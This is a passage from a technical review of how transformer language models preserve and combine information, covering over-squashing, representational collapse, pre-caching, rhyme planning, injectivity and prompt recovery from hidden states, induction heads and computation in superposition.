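When a head finds nothing relevant, it must still put its attention weight somewhere, often on the first token. Rizwan and colleagues cite measurements by Qiu and colleagues on a model with 15 billion parameters, in which the first token received 46.7% of all attention. A gate that lets heads write nothing reduced this to 4.8% and raised the score on RULER, a long-context test, from 31.7 to 58.8 at 128,000 tokens. This doesn't prove that attention to the first token caused the poor score, since such attention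 does little harm when a head has nothing to read. In Rizwan and colleagues' own experiments, attention to the first token and the unevenness of recall across positions changed independently. However, their models had only about a million parameters, and the gate did not reproduce its published effect in them.

### Over-squashing

In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) studied how strongly the final state at the last position, $y_n$, responds to a small change in the embedding $x_i$ of an earlier token. They proved a bound that adds up all paths between the two:

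$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial y_n}{\partial x_i} \right\rVert \le C \sum_{\text{paths}} \; \prod_{\text{layers}} \left(\frac{A}{\beta} + \delta\right)$$

$A$ is the attention weight of the path's step in a layer, and $\beta$ represents the effect of normalisation. The skip connection contributes $\delta$, which is 1 if the path stays at the same position and 0 otherwise. Early tokens have many paths to the last position, while the last token has only one, which stays at that position. Information from some tokens can therefore weaken before it reaches the last position, which researchers call over-squashing.

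In one example, three tokens pass through two attention layers in which every position attends evenly to itself and all earlier ones. Without skip connections, the final state at the third position consists of 61% first token, 28% second and 11% third. With more layers, the first token's share approaches 100%, which Barbero and colleagues prove under certain assumptions. With skip connections, the shares after two layers are 32%, 24% and 44%, so the third token has the largest share and the second has the smallest.

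Language models show a similar pattern with long texts, retrieving facts better from the beginning and the end than from the middle. Barbero and colleagues attribute the advantage at the beginning to the larger number of paths, and the advantage at the end to attention learning in training to give more weight to recent text.

The bound is an upper limit, so a large value doesn't guarantee that a token's information arrives. The derivation also treats the attention weights as independent of the input, but real heads can change their weights with the text and concentrate almost entirely on one position. The even weights in the example are therefore a poor guide to a head that retrieves a particular fact.

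### Representational collapse

Two different texts can also lead to almost the same final state. Barbero and colleagues compare a sequence with a copy that repeats the last token once. They prove that the two final states become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows, if information about position fades with distance.

Low numerical precision can make slightly different attention outputs identical. Suppose a head attends evenly to a row of ones that ends in a zero. The average over $n$ digits is $1 - 1/n$, or about 0.9967 for both 300 and 301 digits. Just below 1, bfloat16 numbers are about 0.004 apart, so the two averages round to the same number. Beyond 512 digits the average rounds to exactly 1, the same as for a row with no zero. The zero is still in the stream at its own position, but this head's output no longer reflects it.

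In Gemma 7B, the final states for two rows of ones that differed by one digit were nearly indistinguishable at a length of about 50. They remained distinguishable at greater lengths when the digits varied, and a comma after every third digit kept them clearly distinct. When asked for the last digit of a row of ones ending in a zero, Gemini 1.5 began to answer "one" at a length of only 300. It did much better when the zero came first, or when the prompt included a hint to check carefully.

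The hint's success suggests that the zero was still available in the cache and that the model had not retrieved it. The experiments show that collapse happens, but not that it is common, because long rows of identical tokens are rare in ordinary text. Nikolaou and colleagues later proved that different prompts almost always lead to different final states. Their proof is consistent with these results because it assumes exact arithmetic and sets no minimum distance between the states.

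### Do models store information for later tokens?

Training could teach a model to compute something at one position solely for use at later positions. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) call this pre-caching in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*. In a text of 64 tokens, an average position's keys and values can affect the predictions at about 32 later positions, and training adjusts the weights to improve all of these predictions. The paper's alternative is the "breadcrumbs" hypothesis, that the model computes at each position what helps predict the next token, and these results happen to help at later positions too.

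To separate the two, the paper trained "myopic" models, in which an error at one position does not adjust how the model computes states at earlier positions. Later positions can still read those states.

The first experiment used an artificial task that requires preparation for later positions. At each position $n$, the model receives a random number $x_n$ and usually has to return it, but sometimes has to return the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the ten previous numbers. A two-layer model can compute one sine at each position and add up the stored results later. When the sum was the correct output 30% of the time, the normal model had an error of 0.003 and the myopic model had an error of 1.03. Always answering zero would give an error of 1.26. Linear probes found $\sin(10x_n)$ after the first layer of the normal model, although the output at position $n$ didn't require it.

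On ordinary text the difference was much smaller. A normally trained GPT-2 with 124 million parameters had a loss of 3.28, and a myopic one had a loss of 3.40. A model that could not read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model still got about 94% of the benefit of reading them. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what small language models pass on. The gap between normal and myopic models grew with model size, up to 2.8 billion parameters. The researchers started those runs from normally trained models, which may already have contained pre-cached features, so the results may understate the gap.

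Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, with a loss of 3.29 for myopic models and 2.53 for normal ones. Their method seems stricter because, as they describe it, it also stops errors at later positions from adjusting the key and value matrices, whereas Wu and colleagues allowed those adjustments. Some of the larger gap could therefore come from heads that weren't trained to make their contents easy to read. Probes for grammatical features worked about equally well in both kinds of model, so these features don't depend on pre-caching.

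A model can also leave useful information for later positions because it uses the same weights at every position. If a feature is useful at some positions, the model may compute it at others where it isn't needed. A transformer trained on the board game Othello learned even the squares that made no difference to the next legal move, though less well than the others. Both pre-caching and the shared weights contributed to this.

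### Planning a rhyme

Choosing a future word in advance requires more than storing a useful feature. Beckmann and Butlin cite an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues in which Claude had to continue a poem after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A feature for "rabbit" was active at the line break, before the model wrote the line that ended with that word. Beckmann and Butlin regard this feature as similar to an intention, which attention then carries to later positions.

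Predicting a later word from a model's early state doesn't prove that the model planned it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many later numbers, although the task needs no plan. The paper requires evidence that the model works backwards from the goal to words that lead up to it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) also requires causal evidence, namely a feature that encodes the future token and influences whether the model produces it.

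How far ahead stored information reaches also depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), early states were only weakly related to later ones when models generated strings from a formal grammar, but stayed related to them when models had to find a path. For ordinary text, Rofin and colleagues tested whether the features of Gemma 2 2B that mainly affect later predictions also help a probe predict tokens up to five places ahead. They found a negative correlation, which supports the breadcrumbs hypothesis for looking ahead over short distances.

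Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied rhyming couplets in models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In the largest model of each family, a linear probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme well. Ma and Rui then tested whether the models used this information by replacing the state at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the new lines then followed the other rhyme. In all the other models, this replacement had almost no effect, but replacing the state at the rhyme word still changed the rhyme.

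In Gemma-3-27B, the rhyme word's state stopped affecting the rhyme at around layer 30, just as the state at the line break began to determine it. Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five heads in layers 28 and 30, three of which put at least 95% of their attention weight on the rhyme word. Changing only what these five heads passed from the rhyme word to the line break switched the rhyme in 57% of cases, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole state. These percentages are rough because the experiment used only five pairs of poems, but a few heads seem to transfer most of the information, even though the architecture offers many other paths. The other models apparently didn't need a copy at the line break, because every later position could still read the rhyme word directly from the cache.

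## How much of the prompt can be recovered from internal states

Recoverability is the weakest of the four senses of "preserved", and the only one with a general proof. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that almost every decoder-only transformer is injective, meaning that different prompts always lead to different final states at the last position.

The theorem is about prompts, but it also covers intermediate results, because anyone who can recover the prompt "(3 + 4) * 2" from the last state can recompute the 7, even if a later layer has erased it.

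### Why two prompts almost never share a state

Two prompts collide if they give exactly the same state. Suppose a model has a one-dimensional stream and a single attention layer, which averages the embeddings of all positions, multiplies the average by $v$ and adds the result to the stream. If the tokens A and B have the embeddings $a$ and $b$, the last state is $b + v(a+b)/2$ for the prompt "A B" and $b + vb$ for "B B". The difference is

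$$\frac{v(a-b)}{2}$$

so the prompts collide only if $v = 0$ or $a = b$. In the three-dimensional space of all settings of $a$, $b$ and $v$, these two conditions describe two flat planes. The planes have no volume, so a randomly chosen setting has a probability of zero of lying on one of them. Mathematicians say that they have measure zero.

A real model has billions of weights and a far more complicated formula, but its state is still a real-analytic function of the weights, meaning that near any setting of the weights, a convergent power series gives the state exactly. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. Matrix products, softmax, normalisation and smooth activation functions are all real-analytic, but ReLU is not, because max(0, x) is zero for every negative x but not everywhere.

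The second step is to show that the difference between the two states isn't zero at every parameter setting, which requires only one setting that separates the prompts. If the prompts end in different tokens, Nikolaou and colleagues set all attention and MLP weights to zero, leaving only the embeddings, and give the two tokens different embeddings. For prompts of different lengths, they use different position vectors instead. If the prompts differ only earlier, they set one head in the first layer to attend from the last position to the first mismatch and copy a feature that only one of the two mismatched tokens has. The settings at which both prompts produce the same state therefore have measure zero. Only a finite number of prompts fit into the context window, so the settings at which at least one pair of prompts produces the same state also have measure zero.

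Random initial weights therefore avoid collisions with probability one, but training could still move them into the bad set. A gradient step turns the weights $\theta$ into $\theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ the step size. For the loss $\theta^2$ and a step size of 0.5, this gives $\theta - 0.5 \times 2\theta = 0$, so every starting value ends at the same point. To rule this out, Nikolaou and colleagues look at the determinant of the step's Jacobian, which is zero wherever the step flattens the space. The determinant is real-analytic as well, so it's enough to find one point where it isn't zero. With all weights at zero, their calculation gives

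$$(1 - \eta^2 \lVert w \rVert^2)^d$$

where $d$ is the width of the stream and $w$ is the difference between a uniform prediction and the correct one. The length of $w$ is below one, so the determinant is positive for any step size between 0 and 1, which is the range the theorem covers.

Real training doesn't fully meet these conditions. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* extends the argument to Adam, a widely used optimiser, but excludes gradient clipping and low-precision updates, which are both common. Computers also store weights with finite precision, so a set of measure zero can still contain some of the values the weights can take. The theorem is therefore a strong reason to expect few collisions in real models, but it doesn't rule them out.

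### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and Python code and compared the last states of all pairs, about 5 billion in total. They counted a distance below 0.000001 as a collision and found none. The table gives the smallest distance between the last states of any two prompts in four of the models.

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
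|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

The distances between the states of different prompts grow with depth, but the state vectors also get longer, so this growth doesn't show that later layers separate prompts better. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* divided small distances of this kind by the average length of the state vectors and found that the ratios stayed roughly stable across the layers of Llama and Qwen models.

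In a second search, Nikolaou and colleagues took the 10 prompts with the closest states, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs. That is ten times the number of pairs in the vocabulary of Gemma 3 1B, one of the two models they searched, so they seem to have compared only continuations of the same prompt. These differ only in their last token, whose embedding enters the final position's stream directly. A difference early in a long prompt has to reach the last position through attention, so it is more likely to become faint. The first search hardly tested this case either, because few pairs in a random sample of ordinary texts differ in just one early token. Neither search would have found the long rows of ones that gave nearly indistinguishable final states in Gemma 7B.

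Rounding can also make different states identical. If we round every entry of a $d$-dimensional state to a grid with step size $\delta$, each entry moves by at most $\delta/2$, so the whole vector moves by at most $\sqrt{d}\,\delta/2$. Two states therefore remain distinct if they were more than $\sqrt{d}\,\delta$ apart. The last layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, and the smallest distance between states in the sample is 0.620, so any step below about 0.0097 keeps the states of the sampled prompts distinct.

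*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* tested coarser grids on the instruction-tuned version of the same model. No pairs of prompts collided at 8 bits per entry, but 1,713 pairs collided at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. The grid had to cover the largest entry in the layer, so a few very large entries could leave hardly any levels for the others.

Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights to 4 bits and found no collisions. This changes the network but doesn't round the states it produces. The smallest distance between states rose by at least half in all three models they compared. A coarser copy of a model is unlikely to preserve more about its prompts, so the raw distance seems to be a poor measure of how much a state preserves.

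The apparent effect of longer contexts also depends on how distance is measured. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* reports that the distance between states per differing token shrinks as contexts get longer. Unrelated texts differ at almost every position, so longer texts have more differing tokens, and this ratio would fall even if the states stayed equally far apart. Relative to the norm of the state vectors, the smallest distances were fairly stable between 16 and 512 tokens.

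### Recovering the text token by token

Nikolaou and colleagues also developed an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers the exact prompt from the states of all positions at one layer. It works from left to right. The state at each position depends only on the token there and the tokens before it, so once the earlier tokens are known, SipIt can find the next one by testing which candidate produces the observed state.

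Suppose the vocabulary consists of a, b and c, with the embeddings 1, 2 and 4, and the model adds half the average of all embeddings so far to the current one. The observed states are 3 and 5.5. At the first position, a would give 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, b would give 3 and c would give 6, so the first token is b. At the second position, after b, the candidates give:

- a: 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75
- b: 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3
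- c: 4 + 0.5 × 3 = 5.5

The second token is c, so the prompt is "b c". Recovering a 20-token prompt this way takes at most about a million trials with GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, although there are about $10^{94}$ possible prompts. SipIt usually needs far fewer trials, because it uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first.

On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SipIt recovered every token from GPT-2 small in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying the tokens in random order also worked but took over an hour. With 4-bit versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, SipIt recovered all 50 ten-token prompts, trying only about 0.2% of the vocabulary at each position. It tolerates noise as long as the error in each state is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates.

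These results are weaker evidence of preservation than a perfect score suggests. SipIt already has the earlier tokens when it recovers each new one, so each state only has to identify the token at its own position. That takes about 16 bits for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the skip connections carry the token's embedding up through the layers. SipIt would still succeed if the last state had lost nearly everything about the earlier text, because it reads each token from the state at that token's position.

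A search can fail to recover a prompt even when the hidden states contain enough information to identify it. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) tried to recover prompts from GPT-2 small using a different search from SipIt's. The method first looks for any embedding that reproduces the state, whether or not it belongs to a token, and then tests the tokens nearest to it. With up to 2,000 candidates per position, it recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly. With 10,000 candidates and a longer search, it recovered 97.5%. In a direct comparison, SipIt recovered every prompt and was at least 27 times as fast, so the prompts the other method missed were still recoverable from the states.

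Most of the errors were in common tokens such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Słowikowski and Majewski explain that the embeddings of these tokens lie close together, so a slightly inaccurate search ends at the wrong one. Names, technical terms and digits were easier to recover. The method can also detect its own failures without knowing the text, because a wrong token doesn't reproduce the observed state.

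Stored internal states are a privacy risk if an attacker can recover the prompt from them at all. An attacker with the model's weights can run it thousands of times to do so, and Nikolaou and colleagues therefore argue that these states deserve the same legal protection as the prompt. A later layer of the model can't carry out such a search because it gets only one pass over the stream, with fixed weights, so the model itself may be unable to recover what SipIt can.

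### Starting from the last state alone

The theorem is about the last state alone, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave open how to recover a prompt from it efficiently. In the example with a three-token vocabulary, the nine possible two-token prompts all give different last states, so a last state of 5.5 is enough to identify "b c". But without the state at the first position, we would have to search through whole prompts, and their number grows exponentially with length. The first token also affects the last state less than the second does. Replacing b with a at the start changes the last state from 5.5 to 5.25, while replacing c with b at the end changes it to 3.

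*Rep2Text* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) trained an adapter that converts a model's state at the last token into input for a second language model, which then writes out the text. For 16-token passages from Wikipedia, this recovered about half of the tokens. The overlap with the original, ignoring word order and using the best layer of each model, ranged from 0.46 for Llama-3.2-3B to 0.64 for Gemma-7B. For pairs of neighbouring words, it was only 0.25 to 0.42. The topic was much easier to recover, with scores between 0.86 and 0.92. In longer passages, the meaning was also recovered better than the exact words.

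Recovery drops sharply in longer texts. In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) trained decoders to recover the text from the last-layer state at the final position, and counted a token as correct only if it was in the right place.

| Model | 16 tokens | 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 34.8% | 11.2% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
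| Qwen 3, 0.6 billion parameters | 35.7% | 12.7% | 6.6% | 5.6% |

At 512 tokens, the state contains almost nothing the decoder can use. In a smaller transformer that Badger trained, the decoder recovered 5.0% of the tokens, compared with 4.7% when the same kind of network had random weights. The theorem also applies to random weights, so almost every such network gives each prompt its own state, but a trained decoder can still learn almost nothing about the prompt from that state.

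To check the method, Badger trained a transformer to pack 512 tokens into one vector and reproduce them. It got 43% of the tokens right, and a new decoder trained on its finished vectors got 34%. The method therefore misses some information, but it works reasonably well on vectors that training has made easy to decode. A language model could store the text in a form that is harder to decode, so the 5% is a lower limit on what the state contains. Each decoder was allowed about 24 hours of training on a modern GPU, and longer training might recover more.

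Badger objects to the word "invertible" on similar grounds. Almost any network with high-dimensional outputs gives a different output for each input in a finite set, so he proposes calling a model invertible only if someone can find the inverse with a feasible amount of computation. By this standard, the models in the table are poorly invertible from their last state. He argues that this should be expected, since predicting the next token usually requires only a few of the earlier ones, and the model can look these up again because it still has access to the whole text.

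Nikolaou and colleagues claim that when a probe or an inversion method fails, "it is not because the information is missing". With exact arithmetic, this is true in the sense that the states still determine the prompt, however small the differences between them are. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the theorem to the model's output, where different prompts almost surely give different next-token probabilities. These differences can also be tiny, for example between two prompts that should both be completed with "Paris".

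*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) accepts the theorem but treats as open how the recoverable information relates to the directions the model uses for its predictions. If the hidden states of two prompts differ mainly along directions that barely affect the prediction, an attacker may be able to tell the prompts apart even though the model's predictions for them are nearly the same.

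### How much a 16-bit state can hold

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but at 16 bits per number, the last state of Llama 3.1 8B has only 65,536 bits. A token from the model's vocabulary carries up to 16.97 bits, and

$$\frac{65{,}536}{16.97} \approx 3{,}860$$

Beyond about 3,860 tokens, there are more possible sequences than possible states, so some sequences must share a last state, whatever the weights are. The model accepts prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, but the collision tests in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* stopped at 512.

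Ordinary text is much more predictable than a sequence of arbitrary tokens. If it carries about 3 bits per token, the same state could in principle distinguish such texts up to about 22,000 tokens long. The real limit is probably much lower, because a trained model's states fill only a small part of the available range. Badger's results suggest that the texts a decoder can readily recover are far shorter still.

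Because of finite precision, a single state, such as the last one, cannot preserve every long prompt. This limit does not apply to the K/V cache, which grows with the text. In Llama 3.1 8B, the value vectors alone take up about 524,000 bits per position, and a token takes at most 17 bits, so the cache has ample room to identify every token at its own position.

### Whether skip connections or superposition deserve the credit

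The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues suggests that injectivity needs neither skip connections nor superposition, so the theorem doesn't confirm that these preserve information. The paper doesn't address that question.

The proof uses skip connections, but it should also work without them. It sets all attention and MLP weights to zero, so the embedding reaches the last layer only through the skip connections. However, the proof needs only one setting of the weights that separates two prompts. A network without skip connections also has such settings, for example weights that copy a distinguishing number from layer to layer, and it is still real-analytic. The part of the proof about training should also carry over, because the output doesn't depend on the stream when all weights are zero.

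Skip connections change the size of the differences. In the earlier example of two positions that average their values without skip connections, each layer multiplied the difference between them by 0.4, so about $3 \times 10^{-26}$ of it would remain after 64 layers. An injective map can shrink a difference this much, but 16-bit arithmetic would round what remains away.

The proof doesn't depend on superposition either. It requires a stream of only four dimensions, regardless of vocabulary size or prompt length. At 16 bits per number, four dimensions hold 64 bits, enough to distinguish arbitrary sequences of at most three tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000. The theorem can therefore hold for a model whose states are useless in practice. It also holds for untrained networks, which haven't learned any features that could share the space. To find out what superposition contributes, researchers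 have to measure how many features a layer can read at realistic noise levels, which the theorem doesn't address.

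## How later layers combine stored information

Even if a search can recover a result from the stream, the model can use it only if a later layer can read it and combine it with something else. The best-understood example is the induction head, an attention head that continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. If "Michael Jordan" appeared earlier and "Michael" appears again, the head raises the score of "Jordan". Elhage and colleagues found these heads in two-layer models without MLPs, and showed that they depend on information that another head, in the layer below, writes to the stream.

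### A note for a later head

Take the text "Michael Jordan Michael" and a stream with four dimensions. The first two hold the current token, (1, 0) for "Michael" and (0, 1) for "Jordan", and the last two start out empty. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and writes the token it finds there into the last two dimensions. The streams then look like this:

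| Position | Current token | Previous token |
|---|---|---|
| first "Michael" | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| "Jordan" | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| second "Michael" | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

An induction head in the second layer takes its query from the current token and each position's key from the token just before that position. The query at the second "Michael" is (1, 0), which matches only the key at "Jordan". If this match scores 4 and the others score 0, "Jordan" gets 96% of the attention. The head takes each position's value from the token at that position, so it writes about (0.04, 0.96), which is almost exactly the vector for "Jordan".

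This works only because the note is stored in its own directions. If the first head wrote the previous token into the same two dimensions as the current one, the streams at "Jordan" and at the second "Michael" would both be (1, 1), which records the two names but not their order. No later head could then distinguish the two positions. The note also has to stay large relative to the rest of the stream. If other writes dilute it to half its size in the normalised stream, the score drops from 4 to 2 and the attention on "Jordan" falls to 79%.

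Elhage and colleagues tested their account on random tokens repeated in the same order. The induction heads still attended to the right token, so they can't have relied on which words usually go together. The team also found that the two-layer model gained little from passing content through two heads in turn, with the second copying what the first had written. The first layer's output there mostly affected where later heads attended and had little effect on what they copied. The team expected chains of copying to matter more in larger models.

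### Two steps to Austin

Larger models also combine information from the prompt with facts stored in their weights. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". It uses an attribution graph, which estimates how much each active feature contributed to later ones. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". Texas appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so it is an intermediate result, like the seven in (3 + 4) * 2.

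The last step needs both ingredients. "Texas" alone would also fit Houston, and "capital" alone would fit any capital. If each feature is 1 when present and 0 otherwise, a neuron that computes max(0, Texas + capital − 1) responds only when both are there, and it can then write "Austin". (A real model would spread this over many neurons.)

The graph is only a hypothesis, because the researchers computed it on a simplified stand-in for the model. To test it, they replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still said Dallas, so this is good evidence that later layers use the stored state features. The test doesn't rule out that the model also connects Dallas with Austin directly, which it could have learned from the many texts that mention both.

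### When a fact arrives too late

A combination can fail even if the stream holds everything it needs, because each layer has its own weights. A fact stored in the MLP of layer 22 helps only if its cue is in the stream by the time that layer runs. Suppose a 40-layer model has most of its knowledge of state capitals in layers 18 to 24, and the prompt names Marfa, a small town in Texas, instead of Dallas. The model may need until layer 28 to work out the state. A probe would then find "Texas" in the stream, but no remaining layer could turn it into "Austin".

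A researcher can check whether the fact came too late by copying the stream from layer 28 into layer 15 and running the later layers again. If the model now gives the right answer, the fact had come too late. A wrong answer would be harder to interpret, because layer 15 may represent Texas along a different direction than layer 28 does. The model can avoid the problem by writing "Texas" before it names the capital.

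Induction heads have the simplest form of the same weakness. If the previous-token head is in the same layer as the induction head, the key at "Jordan" doesn't yet contain the information about the previous token. A single-layer model therefore can't form this kind of induction head.

### Keeping pairs together

When a text contains several items of the same kind, the model also has to represent which features belong to which item. For the sentence "Ann sold the car to Bob", a vector that only adds up features for Ann, Bob, seller and buyer would be the same as for "Bob sold the car to Ann". Researchers call this the binding problem.

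Vector symbolic architectures, a family of methods for representing symbols as long vectors, solve it by multiplication. For example, let

- seller = (1, −1, 1, −1) and buyer = (1, 1, −1, −1)
- Ann = (1, 1, 1, −1) and Bob = (1, 1, −1, 1)

Multiplying seller and Ann entry by entry gives (1, −1, 1, 1), and multiplying buyer and Bob gives (1, 1, 1, −1). Their sum is (2, 0, 2, 0), whereas the sentence with the names swapped would give (2, 0, −2, 0). To find the seller, we multiply the sum by seller, which gives (2, 0, 2, 0). The dot product of this vector with Ann is 4 and with Bob is 0, so the seller was Ann. With random vectors in many dimensions, some interference would remain.

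In *Attention as Binding*, Dhayalkar (2026) interprets attention as an approximate version of this method. In this interpretation, keys hold roles such as "seller", values hold the names that fill them, and a query for the seller retrieves Ann. The residual stream then adds up many such results. The comparison is most accurate when the keys are nearly perpendicular and each head concentrates on a few positions. When these conditions fail, Dhayalkar expects models to confuse variables or swap roles.

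The paper is a conceptual argument without experiments. Dhayalkar concedes that learned keys overlap, that many heads serve several functions and that later layers mix roles with their contents. He proposes ways to measure how closely a head resembles the ideal, but leaves open the conditions under which attention would be equivalent to it.

A more basic difference is that attention keeps the key and the value separate instead of multiplying a role and a name into one vector. The two belong together only because they come from the same position. When a head copies "Ann" to a later position, it doesn't copy the key, so the stream there records that Ann was the seller only if the head writes her name along directions that later layers connect with sellers. The linear attention layers in models like Kimi K3 fit the account better, because they store a sum of products of keys and values.

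### Computing with shared neurons

"Texas" and "capital" share the stream with thousands of other features, and a layer has far fewer neurons than there are useful combinations. Elhage and colleagues therefore extended their toy model of storage to see whether a network could also compute on features in superposition. They trained networks to return the absolute value of each feature. This normally takes two neurons per feature, because |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and a network with 3 features and 6 neurons learned this solution. They then gave another network 100 features and only 40 neurons, enough for 20 features at two neurons each. Each neuron was used for a single feature when the features were often active, but many neurons were used for several when the features were rarely active.

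Some of these shared neurons caused larger errors in one feature's output than in another's. Suppose a neuron computes max(0, 2a − 0.5b) and adds half of the result to the output for a and twice the result to the output for b. If only a is active, with a value of 1, the output for a is correctly 1, but the output for b is 4 instead of 0. If only b is active, with a value of −1, the output for b is correctly 1, and the output for a is only 0.25 too high. To limit the error in b's output, a second neuron subtracted a large amount from it whenever a would have caused a false signal. The result was negative, so the final ReLU set it to zero.

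Recognising combinations is closer to what a language model has to do. A hand-built network in *Computation in superposition* recognises the names of eight athletes with six neurons. Each neuron covers four athletes and outputs 1 if the first and last names both belong to its group, even if they belong to different people. Each athlete has a different set of three neurons, and the network accepts a name if at least three neurons output 1. "Peyton Manning" activates three neurons, but "Peyton Ruth" activates only two, because Peyton Manning and Babe Ruth share two neurons. The same design would need only 12 neurons for 64 athletes.

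When the researchers trained a six-neuron network on this task, it only partly used the shared-neuron method. Other neurons gave each first name a number and the matching last name its negative, for example 3 for "Michael" and −3 for "Jordan". A matching pair adds up to zero, and two neurons are enough to detect any other sum. This works for any number of athletes as long as no name appears in more than one pair. But "Michael Jordan" and "Babe Ruth" both give zero, so the sum doesn't identify the athlete. To look up Jordan's sport, a later layer would have to use the two names, which the skip connection in a transformer would still carry.

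### All pairs at once

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni et al., 2024) proves that one layer can approximately compute the AND of every pair of its input features with far fewer neurons than pairs. The main idea is to connect each feature to a random set of neurons. Suppose there are 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, and each feature feeds a random tenth of the neurons. Each neuron outputs the number of active features feeding it minus one, or zero if that is negative. Any two features A and B then share about 100 neurons, and a later layer can read "A and B" by averaging the outputs of those neurons.

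If only A and B are active, all 100 neurons output 1 and the average is 1. If A and C are active instead, only about 10 of the 100 neurons also receive C, so the average is about 0.1. In this way, 10,000 neurons give usable readings for all 499,500 pairs. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, the number of neurons needed for a fixed accuracy grows only as the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of features. If the input features are themselves in superposition, the number of neurons needed grows roughly as the square root of the number of features.

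Random connections can compute such combinations, so a network may provide them without having learned them. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a toy network that learned to compute pairwise combinations with weights that took only two values. When the first layer had fixed random weights instead, training only the rest gave a similar pattern of readouts. A probe for "Texas and capital" could therefore succeed at a layer that never learned to combine them, so interventions are even more important for combinations than for single features.

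The small errors become a problem when a network takes many steps, because each step starts from the errors of the last. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate computing layers with layers that clean up the readings. For a single reading, a function that does this is

$$\max(0,\, 2x - 0.5) - \max(0,\, 2x - 1.5)$$

The cleaning step turns every value below 0.25 into 0 and every value above 0.75 into 1. The construction has to do this while features share neurons. For a circuit with $n$ features at each step, of which at most $k$ are active, it needs a width of about $n^{2/3}k^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. With a million features, this width is 10,000 if one feature is active but a million if ten are, which is no smaller than giving each feature its own neuron. The proof shows that long computations in superposition are possible, but for a stream with 50 active features it guarantees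 a benefit only if $n$ is above 15 billion.

### Computing takes more room than storing

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved limits that hold for any design, mainly by counting the bits needed to specify a task. Suppose a network has 1,000 input features and should compute 1,000 particular pairs of them. There are 499,500 possible pairs, so specifying one takes about 19 bits, and specifying the whole task takes about 19,000. Different tasks need different weights, so the weights must hold at least 19,000 bits. At 8 bits per weight, a single square matrix would need at least 49 rows and columns.

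In general, computing $m$ such results takes on the order of $m \log m$ weights and $\sqrt{m \log m}$ neurons, so $n$ neurons can compute at most about $n^2/\log n$ results. For 4,096 neurons, the formula gives roughly 1.4 million, though the proof leaves a constant factor open. This is far fewer than the $6 \times 10^{17}$ nearly perpendicular directions that fit into a stream of this width. The number of results a layer can compute may therefore limit a model, rather than the number of directions in the stream.

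The limit applies to arbitrary tasks. A regular pattern, such as all pairs that share a certain feature, can take far fewer bits to describe. Adler and Shavit point out that computing all pairs can also take fewer neurons than their limit if the outputs don't have to be in superposition. Each output then has its own place, so the layer doesn't have to fit the results back into a small vector.

They also constructed a network that comes close to the limit and makes no errors. For features that contribute to few outputs, it sends the inputs of each output to a dedicated set of neurons, which can overlap with the sets for other outputs. Adler and Shavit report that small networks have since learned this method through ordinary training. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) uses similar sets of neurons, which act as codes for features, to explain how trained networks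 compute logical expressions. However, the construction assumes that only a few features are active. Allowing $v$ active features multiplies the size of the network by about $v\,2^v \log m$. The factor $v\,2^v$ is 24 for three active features and about $6 \times 10^{16}$ for 50, so the construction isn't a plausible description of a residual stream with many active features.

### A toy model that seemed to compute in superposition

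Proofs show that such computations are possible, but evidence that training produces them is harder to get. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to compute max(0, x) for each of 100 features and add the result to x. A network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest would have an average squared error of about 0.083 per feature. Their network reached about 0.06, so it appeared to compute more functions than it had neurons.

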